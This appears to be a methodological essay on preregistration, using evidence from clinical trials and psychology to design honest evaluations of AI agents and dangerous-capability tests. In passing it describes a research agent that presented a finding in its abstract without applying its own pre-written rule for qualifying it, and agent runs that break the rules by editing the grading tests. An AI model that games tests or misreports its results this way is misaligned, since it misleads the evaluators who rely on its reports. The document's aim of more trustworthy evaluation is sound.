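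The team recommends testing the reviewers' instructions on logs that were not used to write them. This test shows whether the reviewers apply a rule accurately, but not whether the team would have chosen the same rule if the scores had been different. The team published both averages so readers can decide how far to trust the exclusions. If it had published only the second, it would have reported nearly double the original average score, even though it had no stake in any of the 13 agents and had a good reason for removing each task.

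## What preregistration has done in medicine and psychology

An evaluator who expects to exclude faulty tasks could write down the exclusion rules before seeing any scores. Medical researchers have had to make such commitments for about twenty years, and many psychologists now make them voluntarily. There is a fair amount of evidence about what these commitments achieve, but much of it is harder to interpret than it first appears.

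### Who checks the plan

A clinical trial usually measures many things, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and side effects. The primary outcome is the one intended to decide whether the treatment worked, and the rest are secondary. Researchers who choose the primary outcome after seeing the data have a good chance of finding something that improved. Trial registration is meant to prevent this by having researchers enter their outcomes in a public, time-stamped database before the trial begins. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and in 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to require registration for publication.

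Preregistration in psychology is similar to that in medicine, but *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* notes that psychology puts more emphasis on the planned analysis. Researchers post the plan on a public website, normally without anyone reviewing it first.

For a registered report, reviewers judge the question and the methods before the researchers collect any data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that the researchers can then make only minor changes to the plan, and only with the editor's approval. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

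| | Who reviews the plan beforehand | Who compares the paper with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | Not necessarily anyone at the journal that later publishes the trial | The journal's editors, in theory |
| Ordinary preregistration | Usually nobody | Any reviewer or reader who takes the trouble |
| Registered report | The journal's reviewers and editor | The journal's reviewers and editor |

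### Large heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because researchers publish nearly all of them, so unpublished failures could not distort the results much. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

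Twelve of the later trials also found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers could have picked their outcome afterwards, they could have reported 12 to 14 successes (48–56%), close to the rate before 2000. This shows how much switching outcomes could have raised the success rate, but not that the earlier researchers switched theirs.

All the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the effects of other changes around 2000. Medical journals adopted stricter reporting standards at about that time. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and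 Irvin found little support for some other explanations. For example, the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, so tougher comparison treatments probably don't explain the drop. But they state that their design can't show that registration caused it.

The dates of the trials are another reason for doubt. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, which could be years after the trial began. Of the 25 later trials, 18 were first funded before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist, and two of those were published in 2000. Only one of the 18 showed a benefit, as did one of the seven first funded later. Success had therefore already become rare among trials that researchers began planning before they could register them. The researchers may have chosen a primary outcome in an internal document and kept to it, but then the public registry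 deserves less of the credit.

The trials also measured different things, but this explains little of the drop. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as weight, blood pressure or the state of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. But among trials whose primary outcome was death or serious illness, 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards, by a rough sorting of Kaplan and Irvin's list.

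The 8% is probably not typical of rigorous trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The heart trials clearly changed, and registration may well have contributed, but nobody can say how much.

### Positive results in psychology

Psychologists can compare preregistered and ordinary studies from the same period, which avoids confusing the effect of preregistration with changes over time. Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers, and recorded whether the first hypothesis in each was supported. It was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers, according to *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023).

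This large difference could have two causes, because a registered report makes it harder for researchers to change the hypothesis to fit the data and also stops journals from rejecting a study because its hypothesis failed. The second effect alone could produce the whole difference. Suppose that 44% of all psychology studies support their hypothesis and nobody ever changes a hypothesis. If every success is published but only about one failure in thirty is, 96% of published papers will report a success.

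Researchers who choose registered reports may also differ from those who don't. They may be more careful, or they may save their riskiest ideas for a journal that has promised to publish the results even if the idea fails. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment that reduced this problem by comparing some papers with the same lead author or from the same journal. In it, 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports against 57 ordinary papers on similar topics and judged the registered reports much more rigorous and about equally novel and creative.

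Van den Akker and colleagues studied preregistration without a journal's promise to publish. They matched 193 preregistered studies that had earned a badge or a prize with 193 other studies on related topics from the same years. The share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. (The paper's discussion section swaps the two figures.) The average effect was smaller in the preregistered studies, with a correlation of 0.29 against 0.36, but chance could explain that difference.

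Two earlier comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, mixed registered reports with ordinary preregistrations. Van den Akker and colleagues give these rates of positive results:

| Comparison | Kind of preregistration | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | 48% | 66% |
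| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary preregistration only | 69% | 68% |

The difference is largest where every plan went through peer review and disappears where none did. This doesn't establish that preregistration without peer review achieves nothing, because the four teams counted results in different ways and the last comparison has weaknesses that could hide a real effect. For preregistered studies, van den Akker and colleagues counted only planned hypotheses for which the paper gave a result, so they missed any failed hypothesis that researchers had dropped from the paper. For the other studies they counted nearly every result, including minor ones, which they think lowered the rate. The comparison was also imprecise. If the true rate for studies without preregistration was 68%, their confidence interval would allow a rate of about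 55% to 79% for preregistered studies.

Vaccaro cites this study, along with those by Scheel and colleagues and by Schäfer and Schwarz, as early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. Van den Akker and colleagues looked for both differences and could not confirm either. They did find that preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116 in other studies. Researchers had calculated how many participants they needed in 55% of the preregistered studies and 23% of the others. Preregistration may have encouraged better planning, or people who plan well may be more likely to preregister. Finding out which would require randomly assigning research teams to preregister or not, which none of these comparisons did.

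### Switched outcomes in leading medical journals

Registration can discourage outcome switching only if researchers expect somebody to notice. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether anyone did. They checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015, comparing the outcomes in each paper with those in the original protocol or registry entry. All five journals were on a list of those that endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines. CONSORT allows researchers to change their outcomes if they say so in the paper, so the team counted only undeclared changes.

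Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one undeclared discrepancy. Researchers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying that these were new. They declared about 14% of all the outcomes they added.

The total of 58 may overstate the problem, because trials had an average of twelve secondary outcomes and leaving out one was enough to count. Thirteen trials failed to report a primary outcome at all, which is much more serious. Goldacre and colleagues chose not to judge whether the changes affected a trial's conclusions. They cite an earlier review that included eight studies of this question, in which switching had favoured significant results in half the trials.

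The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials:

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 | Said it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 | Published letters after an average of 150 days, without giving the editors' view |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 | Said it would not ordinarily consider letters that only note differences from a registry |
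| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | Published them online, and warned readers against relying on the team's assessments |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 | Published them online, and formally corrected one trial |

Some of the editors' objections were reasonable. The *Annals* editors pointed out that plans can turn out to be wrong, and wrote that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". But CONSORT already allows changes if researchers disclose them. Two journals replied that they lacked space to report every planned outcome, which is hard to accept because the same papers reported several unplanned ones.

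Goldacre and colleagues were a party to this dispute, so their account deserves some caution. But they published their coding for every trial, and they acknowledge two mistakes among 756 discrepancies. When the *New England Journal of Medicine* told reporters that it had found six errors in the team's assessment of a hepatitis trial, the team rejected all six. It replied that in one case the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

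### Undisclosed changes in psychology

Psychologists who preregister also depart from their plans without saying so. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined every article with a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. To earn the badge, authors had to declare that a plan existed, but nobody reviewed the plan.

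The articles had 38 plans in total. Claesen and colleagues set aside 11, either because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis. They compared the other 27 with the published studies. Two studies had followed the plan completely, and one had disclosed every deviation. The remaining 24 had at least one deviation that was not fully disclosed. The most common of these concerned the statistical analysis, in 13 studies, and the rules for excluding data, in 12, both of which can change a result considerably.

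Other deviations were trivial. One team had planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake, and said so. Several authors told Claesen and colleagues that they had left out details they considered standard practice, such as removing duplicate entries from the same internet address. Others had changed an analysis because a reviewer asked them to. Claesen and colleagues did not assess whether the deviations affected the findings, and stress that their evidence doesn't show that anyone manipulated a result.

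The sample is also small and comes from the first few years of preregistration in one journal. Claesen and colleagues cite a later review of 20 gambling studies preregistered between 2017 and 2020. In that review, 65% of the studies had undisclosed deviations, compared with 24 out of 27 in the earlier sample, and adherence improved over time.

A 2023 paper by Protzko and colleagues seemed to make a much stronger case for reform. According to UC Santa Barbara, one of the institutions involved, four laboratories had spent six years discovering and replicating 16 new findings, using preregistration, large samples and other good practices. Protzko and colleagues reported that 86% of the replications succeeded and credited these practices. One of them was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration.

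*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer had objected that the project had not set out to study replicability, and that the researchers had not preregistered the relevant analyses, although the paper said they had. Jessica Hullman, who reviewed the case for the journal, writes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) that the journal's reasons included "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". Hullman also looked for the preregistrations of the pilot studies that the paper mentioned, and found only a handful.

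The main problem was that researchers claimed a preregistration they didn't have, so the retraction isn't evidence that preregistration fails. It is evidence that such a claim can survive peer review at a leading journal. Critics were able to discover the problem because the project's files were public, but they did so only after publication, and the journal's investigation then took more than seven months.

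### Whether a plan can make an inference valid

Some critics think preregistration would achieve little even if everyone followed their plans. Szollosi and colleagues argued this in 2020, and Szollosi and Donkin, in *Is preregistration worthwhile?*, have since restated the argument. They reject the claim that preregistration solves statistical problems, such as the false positives that accumulate when researchers run many tests. They also reject the more modest claim that it encourages researchers to think harder about their theories and methods. In their view, a statistical test is informative only to the extent that its model matches the theory, and preregistering a plan does not improve the match.

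Suppose a psychologist predicts that reminding people of money will make them less generous. If they become more generous instead, the psychologist might say the reminder made them feel rich. Registering the prediction would settle which result counts as a success. But if the theory can explain either result, a success provides little support for it, even when the psychologist follows the plan faithfully.

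*Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) defends the practice as "harm reduction". On this view, preregistration can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve theories, because it limits the damage from selective reporting in the meantime. This seems right, and it means that Szollosi and colleagues have shown that preregistration is limited, not that it is useless. A registered drug trial doesn't need a deep theory of how the drug works to show whether fewer patients died.

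Weak evidence suggests that preregistration makes researchers think harder. Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, questioned 355 researchers, 299 of whom had preregistered a study. Most of the effects respondents reported or expected were positive, and they believed that preregistration improved the quality of their projects. But people who choose to preregister are likely to think well of it, and the survey collected opinions about project quality without measuring it.

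Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) argue in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* that preregistration isn't necessary for valid statistical inference. They are right in principle. If researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes and the treatment has no effect, they have a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold. If they report all 20 tests and divide the threshold by 20, the chance falls to about 5%, and the inference is valid whether or not they registered a plan.

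Wagenmakers, a psychologist who has long advocated preregistration, replies in *The Torture of Straw Men* that this correction works only if you know how many tests were run. A researcher who explores the data without a plan may have ruled out dozens of possibilities by eye, and so can't say what number to divide by. This is the problem of forking paths again. Results from COMPare strengthen the reply, because medical researchers declared so few of the outcomes they had added that readers could not have made the correction.

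The two sides also disagree about plans that researchers didn't fully follow. Advocates have claimed that these plans still give readers much more confidence in the results, if the researchers report the deviations. Devezer and colleagues find no support for this in statistical theory. Wagenmakers answers that the plan at least records how plausible the hypothesis seemed, and which analysis seemed appropriate, before anyone knew the results. People are bad at reconstructing this honestly afterwards, which is a good reason to want the record, but it gives readers no way to work out how much confidence to lose for each deviation.

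Wagenmakers acknowledges that researchers can preregister a poor analysis, and says that preregistration is no "magic potion". Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, says that it makes some abuses harder but doesn't change the incentives behind them.

### Making a plan possible to check

A plan is of little use to outsiders if they can't see it. The *Annals* editors preferred to judge trials by their full protocols, which they considered more reliable than registry entries, but none of the five *Annals* trials that COMPare examined had a public protocol from before the trial. One paper stated that its protocol was available on request. When Goldacre and colleagues asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential, and the journal later corrected the statement. For another trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the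 same period, two in registries and one in a protocol, which can leave researchers almost as free to choose their outcomes as if they had no public plan.

The plan also has to be specific, since nobody can show that a researcher has broken a vague one. Counting deviations therefore tends to favour researchers who commit to less. Claesen and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was too vague to tell whether they had followed it, and they acknowledge that this was unfair to those who had written precise plans. The review of gambling studies could not determine adherence for about 41% of scored items, because the plan or the paper gave too little information.

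Finally, somebody has to compare the paper with the plan. The *New England Journal of Medicine* suggested that interested readers could do this themselves, but it took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial, and few readers will take that long before they trust a paper. In a registered report, the reviewers make the comparison. One journal's *Registered Reports Guidelines* require them to check that the hypotheses match the approved plan and that the researchers followed the registered procedures precisely. Even so, Claesen and colleagues cite a study which found that some of the plans journals had approved were not available to readers.

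The separate effects of these features are unknown because no study has varied them one at a time. Registered reports combine all of them and show the largest difference in results, but they also include a promise to publish, which may matter more than the rest. The main argument for having someone compare the paper with the plan is that Goldacre's and Claesen's teams found many undisclosed changes when they did so. Goldacre and colleagues think journals could make this comparison with less effort than they needed. An outsider has to be almost certain before accusing anyone of misreporting, whereas an editor who notices a discrepancy can ask the authors to explain it before publication.

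## Preregistering an agent evaluation

An agent evaluation is harder to plan than a drug trial. Testers often can't tell where a scaffold will break until they have watched an agent use it, and a provider may withdraw the model before they finish. Two proposals for adapting preregistration to AI appeared in 2026.

### Two proposals

Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026), in *PREP-Eval*, set out a general procedure for evaluating AI systems, modelled on one that data analysts have used since the late 1990s. It has six phases:

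1. Decide what the evaluation is for and what would count as success.
2. Choose the tests and the method of analysis.
3. Write a project plan and register it.
4. Set up and pilot the experiment, then collect the data.
5. Analyse the data.
6. Draw conclusions, explain any departures from the plan and file the final report.

The evaluators register their plan at the end of the third phase, before they collect any data. They can publish it or show it only to selected outsiders. They may revise earlier decisions at any time, but the registered version stays unchanged, so a reader can see how much the evaluators departed from it.

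Vaccaro's template goes into more detail about settings. Researchers register the exact version of each model, the date they used it, every prompt word for word, and the limits on tokens, time and retries. They decide in advance how to handle refusals and garbled answers. If a model grades the results, they register its version and prompt too. They can use several stages if they register the rule for moving between them, such as switching to a reserve set of harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. Vaccaro wrote the template for behavioural experiments, and doesn't discuss manual repairs or restarts from a saved point, which hardly matter when each trial takes seconds.

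The two proposals differ on whether pilot runs come before or after registration. Carro and colleagues have evaluators register first, then pilot and document any changes. Vaccaro lets researchers pilot first if they disclose how many prompts and models they tried and whether the results shaped their hypothesis. Both orders have drawbacks for agent evaluations. If testers register before piloting, they will need to correct the plan's tools and prompts so often that readers could miss an important change, such as a lower success threshold. Registering after the pilots makes the plan more accurate, but the testers may have picked the task because the agent did well on it.

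Testers could avoid both problems by registering the claim, task and success criterion before any pilot, then the scaffold, prompts and budget just before the runs that count. Carro and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that a team can register a light first version, collect comments and revise it.

Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments need preregistered plans more than expensive ones, because researchers can try many versions and publish one. Vaccaro is replying to a 2023 paper by Horton and colleagues on using language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. They wrote about plans for experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Many experts now want people who combine the results of earlier studies to register their reviews too, because they can reanalyse the literature endlessly for almost nothing. Horton and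 colleagues have a better case where readers can afford to repeat an experiment with their own prompts, but few readers will repeat a five-day agent run that costs thousands of dollars.

Planning also takes time. Carro and colleagues answer that evaluators would have to do much of this work later anyway, and that doing it early can reveal problems, such as a test having too few tasks to answer the question. But they concede that their procedure can be counterproductive when time is very short. This is a serious limitation because outside evaluators sometimes get only a few weeks with a model before its release.

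An evaluator who tests one model after another could write a single plan for all of them and add only the name of each new model. This would take little work and would make it obvious when someone changed the routine for one model, although Carro and colleagues think their procedure is poorly suited to routine evaluations. They also mention that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2024 that it used preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality.

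### Plans written after secret pilots

A dishonest developer could run an agent fifty times in private, find a setup that works, and then register that setup as its plan. Vaccaro partly addresses this by requiring researchers to describe their pilots and confirm that they haven't started collecting data. Someone willing to hide fifty runs could lie about both, but a specific false statement is riskier than silence, since a colleague's account or a computing bill could later show it to be false.

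Carro and colleagues rely on public comment to discourage what they call "post-registration", in which a developer registers a plan after secretly finishing the test. If outsiders can ask for changes to the plan, the developer may have to run the test again. This works only if somebody asks for changes and the developer has to make them, as in a registered report.

It would be safer to test the agent on something the developer couldn't have tried. An outside body could supply the tasks after registration, or the plan could cover only models that don't exist yet, as in the study that preregistered for the "next LLM". The developer could still use secret pilots to build a good scaffold, which is legitimate, but not to find out which of the new tasks the agent would happen to pass.

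### A frozen research agent

Preregistration is still rare in AI evaluation. A Manifund funding proposal, *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, reports that a project called Evaluation Cards checked its records of 635 benchmarks and found preregistration details in none of them. The proposal's author is developing software to verify preregistered plans, and so has an interest in highlighting their absence. A benchmark's record is also unlikely to contain the plan for one particular test. Still, the few preregistered agent studies that exist are recent, and most are small.

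Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, tested a system in which an AI agent chooses a research question, does the study and writes a paper. Yamada and colleagues had chosen their system's best manuscripts to submit, but Fujimura wanted to report every run. After 13 development runs and a pilot, Fujimura froze the system and registered a hash of every file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the file is edited. Fujimura planned to count the next five runs and leave out the pilot, and promised not to exclude or repeat any run after seeing its result.

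After three of the five runs had finished successfully, Fujimura amended the plan to count the pilot as the first of the five, then made one more run and cancelled the last. The paper reports this as a deviation and mentions it in the abstract.

Fujimura counted the pilot because it had used the same instructions, models and settings as the later runs. That is a good argument for reporting six runs, but not for cancelling one. A perfect record required two more successes under the original plan but only one under the amended plan, because Fujimura already knew that the pilot had succeeded. If each run had an 80% chance of success, the amendment raised the chance of a perfect record from 64% to 80%. Failure was a real possibility, since two of the five runs finished their drafts with less than 20 minutes to spare.

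The amendment slightly lowered the quality scores. Two AI reviewers with no other part in the project rated the five papers out of 10, and including the pilot reduced one reviewer's average from 5.5 to 5.4 and the other's from 4.25 to 4.1. Fujimura also chose which version of one reviewer's scores to feature after seeing the first set, but both versions averaged 5.4. Readers can check all this because Fujimura disclosed the changes and published every score.

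The research agents departed from their own plans too. In one run, the agent had written a rule for when to qualify its main finding. Its control tests with scrambled data then produced changes as large as those from the real data, but the draft's abstract presented the finding without applying the rule. Another AI model reviewed the draft with the full records and noticed the problem. The agent then rewrote the paper to say that it had not established the effect.

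### Auditing 415 registered experiments

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) compared plans with results on a larger scale. Six models, working alone or in teams, read recent papers on language processing and registered 415 small follow-up experiments. Each registration included a hypothesis, a method and a threshold for one statistic. Other AI agents ran the experiments. Three AI auditors then listed every departure from the registration and judged whether it could have changed the result.

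To test the auditors, Kanke had another model insert a known defect into copies of ten experiments. A majority of the auditors flagged eight of the ten copies and none of the originals. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be from about 44% to 97%.

The auditors agreed poorly about whether an experiment had followed its registration. Pairs of auditors scored between 0.09 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Such scores tend to be low when nearly all cases belong in the same category, which was probably true here, so they may understate the auditors' reliability. Even so, a developer shouldn't use a single AI auditor to certify that it followed its own plan.

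Kanke's results also weaken the argument that open code makes preregistration unnecessary. Kanke deleted the results of each experiment and ran its code again on a new machine. In 403 of 407 cases, the statistic fell on the same side of the threshold. Yet the auditors judged about 10% of the experiments invalid or unfaithful to their registration, so code can produce consistent results even when it runs the wrong experiment. Vaccaro adds that relying on open code leaves the checking to reviewers, who have deadlines and would have to pay for extra runs, whereas the original researchers already know what they tried.

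A registered threshold can also mislead. In one case, four agents or teams registered much the same experiment, and all three reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Three passed a threshold of 5 percentage points, while the fourth missed its threshold of 8. Overall, the reviewers found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold, and inconclusive in a fifth of those that passed. Registration prevents people from moving a threshold but doesn't make it sensible, so a report should include the measured result as well as whether it passed.

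### A biology trial with a null result

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered trial of whether AI helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work. The trial tested people who used AI, not an agent working alone, and Carro and colleagues warn that such studies may need a different kind of protocol. But it is a good example of how the result of a planned analysis can differ from the results of later ones.

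In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. About half could use the internet but not AI, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some safeguards turned off. The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks.

| Analysis | Planned or added later | Result |
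|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (primary outcome) | Planned | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | Planned | 68.8% with AI, 55.3% without; not quite significant |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | Planned as a supporting analysis | 79.7% with AI, 62.5% without; significant |
| Average effect on a typical task | Added later | 1.4 times the success rate with AI, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 |
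| Progress through the steps of four tasks | Added later | AI group ahead at 21 of 22 steps |

Without a plan, the team could have truthfully reported that AI significantly helps beginners grow cells, or that it helps them at almost every step. Because the primary outcome was public, readers can tell that the team looked for a larger effect and didn't find it.

The primary result, however, is weak evidence that AI gives no help. The team had expected 18.8% of participants to finish without AI and 40.4% with it, but only nine people finished. The team calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. A company that cited the 5.2% and 6.6% as proof of safety would be making a rule-out claim that the trial can't support. The later analyses deserve real weight in judging the danger, though even the pooled estimate is compatible with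 no effect.

Preregistration didn't make the team miss these surprises, as some critics fear it does, because the team was free to explore the data and label what it added. Vaccaro recommends confirming such findings in a second preregistered study. That is slow for AI, since this trial's results came out in February 2026, about six months after it ended, and a repeat would probably test newer models.

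The team also changed some of its success criteria. On the second day, it added an easier milestone for a preliminary task because few people were passing. After the trial ended, it cut the required amount of virus to a fifth of the original, explaining that it had given participants too little material to produce the higher amount. It also replaced its planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers.

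When the threshold was lowered after the trial, the people who assessed the samples and analysed the data didn't yet know which participants had used AI, so they couldn't choose a threshold to favour either group. Without that protection, such a late change would normally be alarming, especially for part of the primary outcome. Testers comparing two agents could protect their results in the same way by replacing the agents' names with codes until they have settled all exclusions and scoring disputes. This would work less well if testers could tell from the logs which agent was which, and it can't prevent a change that raises both agents' scores.

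### A plan for a five-day software task

None of these studies had to deal with people rescuing a long run. Imagine a company that wants to know how often its agent can rebuild an old stock-control program in a modern programming language within five days. It could register this plan:

| Item | What the company registers |
|---|---|
| Claim | A rate claim about how often the agent succeeds without help |
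| Success criterion | Within 120 hours, the new program passes all 40 essential tests and at least 95% of 360 others. |
| Versions | The exact model version, a hash of the scaffold's code, and all prompts. If the provider withdraws the model, the series ends. |
| Pilots | Two runs on a different program, with a list of every change the company makes because of them |
| Budget | $3,000 of model use per run. Nobody extends the money or the time. |
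| Number of runs | Ten. Every run that starts counts, and the company doesn't stop early. |
| Restarts | One per run, from scratch, and only when an automatic monitor detects a server fault on a list. A second fault counts as a failure. |
| Grader | Tests that the agent can't see, run on a clean machine. Cheating counts as a failure. |
| Deviations | A dated entry for each, with the reason and the results known at the time |

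The company also registers what people may do during a run:

| Intervention | How it counts |
|---|---|
| Approving a login that only a person can approve | The run continues as unaided, and the company logs the approval. |
| Answering a question from the agent | The run can count only as an assisted success. |
| Giving an unrequested hint, editing a file or fixing a bug | The run counts as a failure, though the company may let it continue to learn more. |

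The restart rule has to be automatic so that testers can't blame a server fault only when a run fails. The monitor restarts every run affected by a fault, including those that are going well, without anyone having to decide whether the fault mattered.

Pilots help the company set a realistic budget. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) describes a team that used practice episodes to measure each model's speed and set time limits that suited the slowest. The team excluded those episodes from its results and made no changes to the code or tasks after 21 November 2026. The company's version rule is stricter than that of Hong and colleagues, who gave participants new models as they came out. Their approach suited a study of what people can do with current AI, but a success rate that mixes two versions of an agent doesn't measure the performance of either version.

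Runs can miss the criterion in different ways. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), a study of agents that rebuild existing applications, defined four outcomes before each run: a clean success, a breach of the rules such as editing the tests, a failure that the agent correctly blamed on a missing login, and a long effort to fix the wrong cause. The study named the last one separately so that nobody could later call it a vague "partial" result. The company could use the same categories to describe its failures without changing the success rate.

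Some repairs to the setup are unavoidable, and a plan can allow for them. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compared several scaffolds, had a preregistration that permitted changes to prompts only for "unambiguous implementation defects". The company could adopt that wording and add that any correction to the grader applies to all ten runs, which would prevent the company from rechecking only the failures. It would publish the scores from before and after the correction.

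Now suppose the ten runs turn out like this:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Unaided success within 120 hours | 5 |
| Success after a person told the agent where to find a password it had asked for | 1 |
| Working program, six hours late | 1 |
| Two server faults | 1 |
| Ordinary failure | 2 |

Under the plan, the company reports five successes in ten runs, or 50%, and mentions the assisted success separately. If it had set the rules after the runs, it could have counted the assisted run and the late one as successes and excluded the run with server faults. That would have given seven successes in nine runs, or 78%, and the company could have defended each decision.

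Even with a preregistered plan, ten runs give an imprecise result. If five succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The company could narrow that range with more runs, but ten already cost up to $30,000. A vendor that wants to advertise the 50% should also publish the range.

Critics could also object that any single choice of scaffold and prompt is arbitrary. Vaccaro proposes registering several setups and a rule for combining their results. The company could do five runs in each of two scaffolds and commit to publishing both rates, though each rate would then be less precise.

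Other kinds of claim need different plans. For a possibility claim, the company could allow several restarts and wouldn't need ten runs, but it should register the maximum number of launches and report how many it used. For a comparison claim, it would give both agents the same number of tries and the same help, and the person classifying the interventions wouldn't know which agent was which.

### What goes into the deviation record

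A record of deviations is most useful if it states how each change could affect the claim. "Scaffold Effects on GAIA" lists several deviations. The plan was to leave the models' reasoning mode on, but the runs had it off because pilots had shown that the cost was unpredictable. The paper argues that this doesn't affect the comparison because reasoning was off for every scaffold. The comparison is fair, but the claim is narrower, since a scaffold that plans for the model may help less when the model can reason for itself. The study also never ran a planned test on held-out questions, which would have helped check whether the models had seen the public questions before.

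It helps to decide in advance what happens after a serious departure from the plan. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the main run used a different agent and outcome measure from the registered ones. The plan required the researchers to report that run as a null result, not as a test of their hypothesis. They then did a second run that followed the plan. Few developers would want to repeat ten five-day runs, so such a rule gives them a strong incentive to check the setup before they start.

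In the imaginary software test, the company could write each entry before starting the next run and record which results it had already seen. Readers can judge the risk from an entry like Fujimura's, which states that three results had come in when the plan changed. If the entry had mentioned only that the pilot used identical settings, the change would have looked harmless.

### A one-sided rule for dangerous capabilities

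A fixed plan is riskier for a rule-out claim, because it can lock in a weak setup. One solution is to let testers add stronger elicitation at any time, as long as they report the new result beside the registered one, but require them to rerun the whole test if they make a change that lowers the score. METR's guidelines have a similar asymmetry.

For example, suppose a company has agreed to act if a model solves at least five of ten hacking tasks. Under the registered conditions, the model solves three. A tester notices that many runs ended because the model ran out of tokens, and repeats the test with four times as many. The model then solves six. The company reports both results and acts because the second meets the threshold.

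In the opposite case, the model solves six tasks under the registered conditions, but two of them with a password that someone left in the system by mistake. Excluding those two would leave four, just below the alarm threshold. Under the one-sided rule, the company removes the password and reruns all ten tasks. Until then, the reported score stays at six, with a note about the password. Rerunning only the two suspect tasks would be less work, but the company would then be looking for errors only among the successes.

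The four honest successes still count whatever happens in the rerun, because one success is enough to show that a model can do a task. A rerun can therefore only add to them, so the company gains nothing by repeating it in the hope of a lower score. If a full rerun is too expensive, the company can keep the higher score and disclose the fault, much as the AI Security Institute did with the router error in its Zero Energy test.

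A company could also get around the rule by raising the alarm threshold from five tasks to six. Rerunning the evaluation can't correct for that, so a new threshold should apply only to models that the company hasn't yet tested.

The rule has two limitations. It would inflate an ordinary success rate, so a company that uses that rate to advertise a product should lead with the registered result. It also doesn't force anyone to look for hidden ability, and a company with a low score could add nothing. The plan therefore has to include a minimum amount of elicitation. It might commit the company to trying two scaffolds, fine-tuning the model, repeating every refused task with the safeguards off, and testing at least one budget several times larger than it expects to need. The minimum won't guarantee that the testers find everything, but outsiders can object to it before the result is known,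 when the company has less reason to defend a low minimum.

### Keeping sensitive plans private

A public plan for a test of dangerous abilities could reveal how an attack works or help a developer train a model for that test. Carro and colleagues therefore let evaluators register privately or share the plan only with a review board or a secure third party.

A company can also publish a hash of the plan and keep the plan secret. After the test, it shows the plan to an auditor, who computes the hash again and confirms that nobody has edited the file. According to the Manifund proposal, Evaluation Cards already mentions hashes of unpublished plans. Anyone can check a guess against the published hash, so if a plan is so short and standard that an outsider could guess its wording, the company should add random text before computing the hash.

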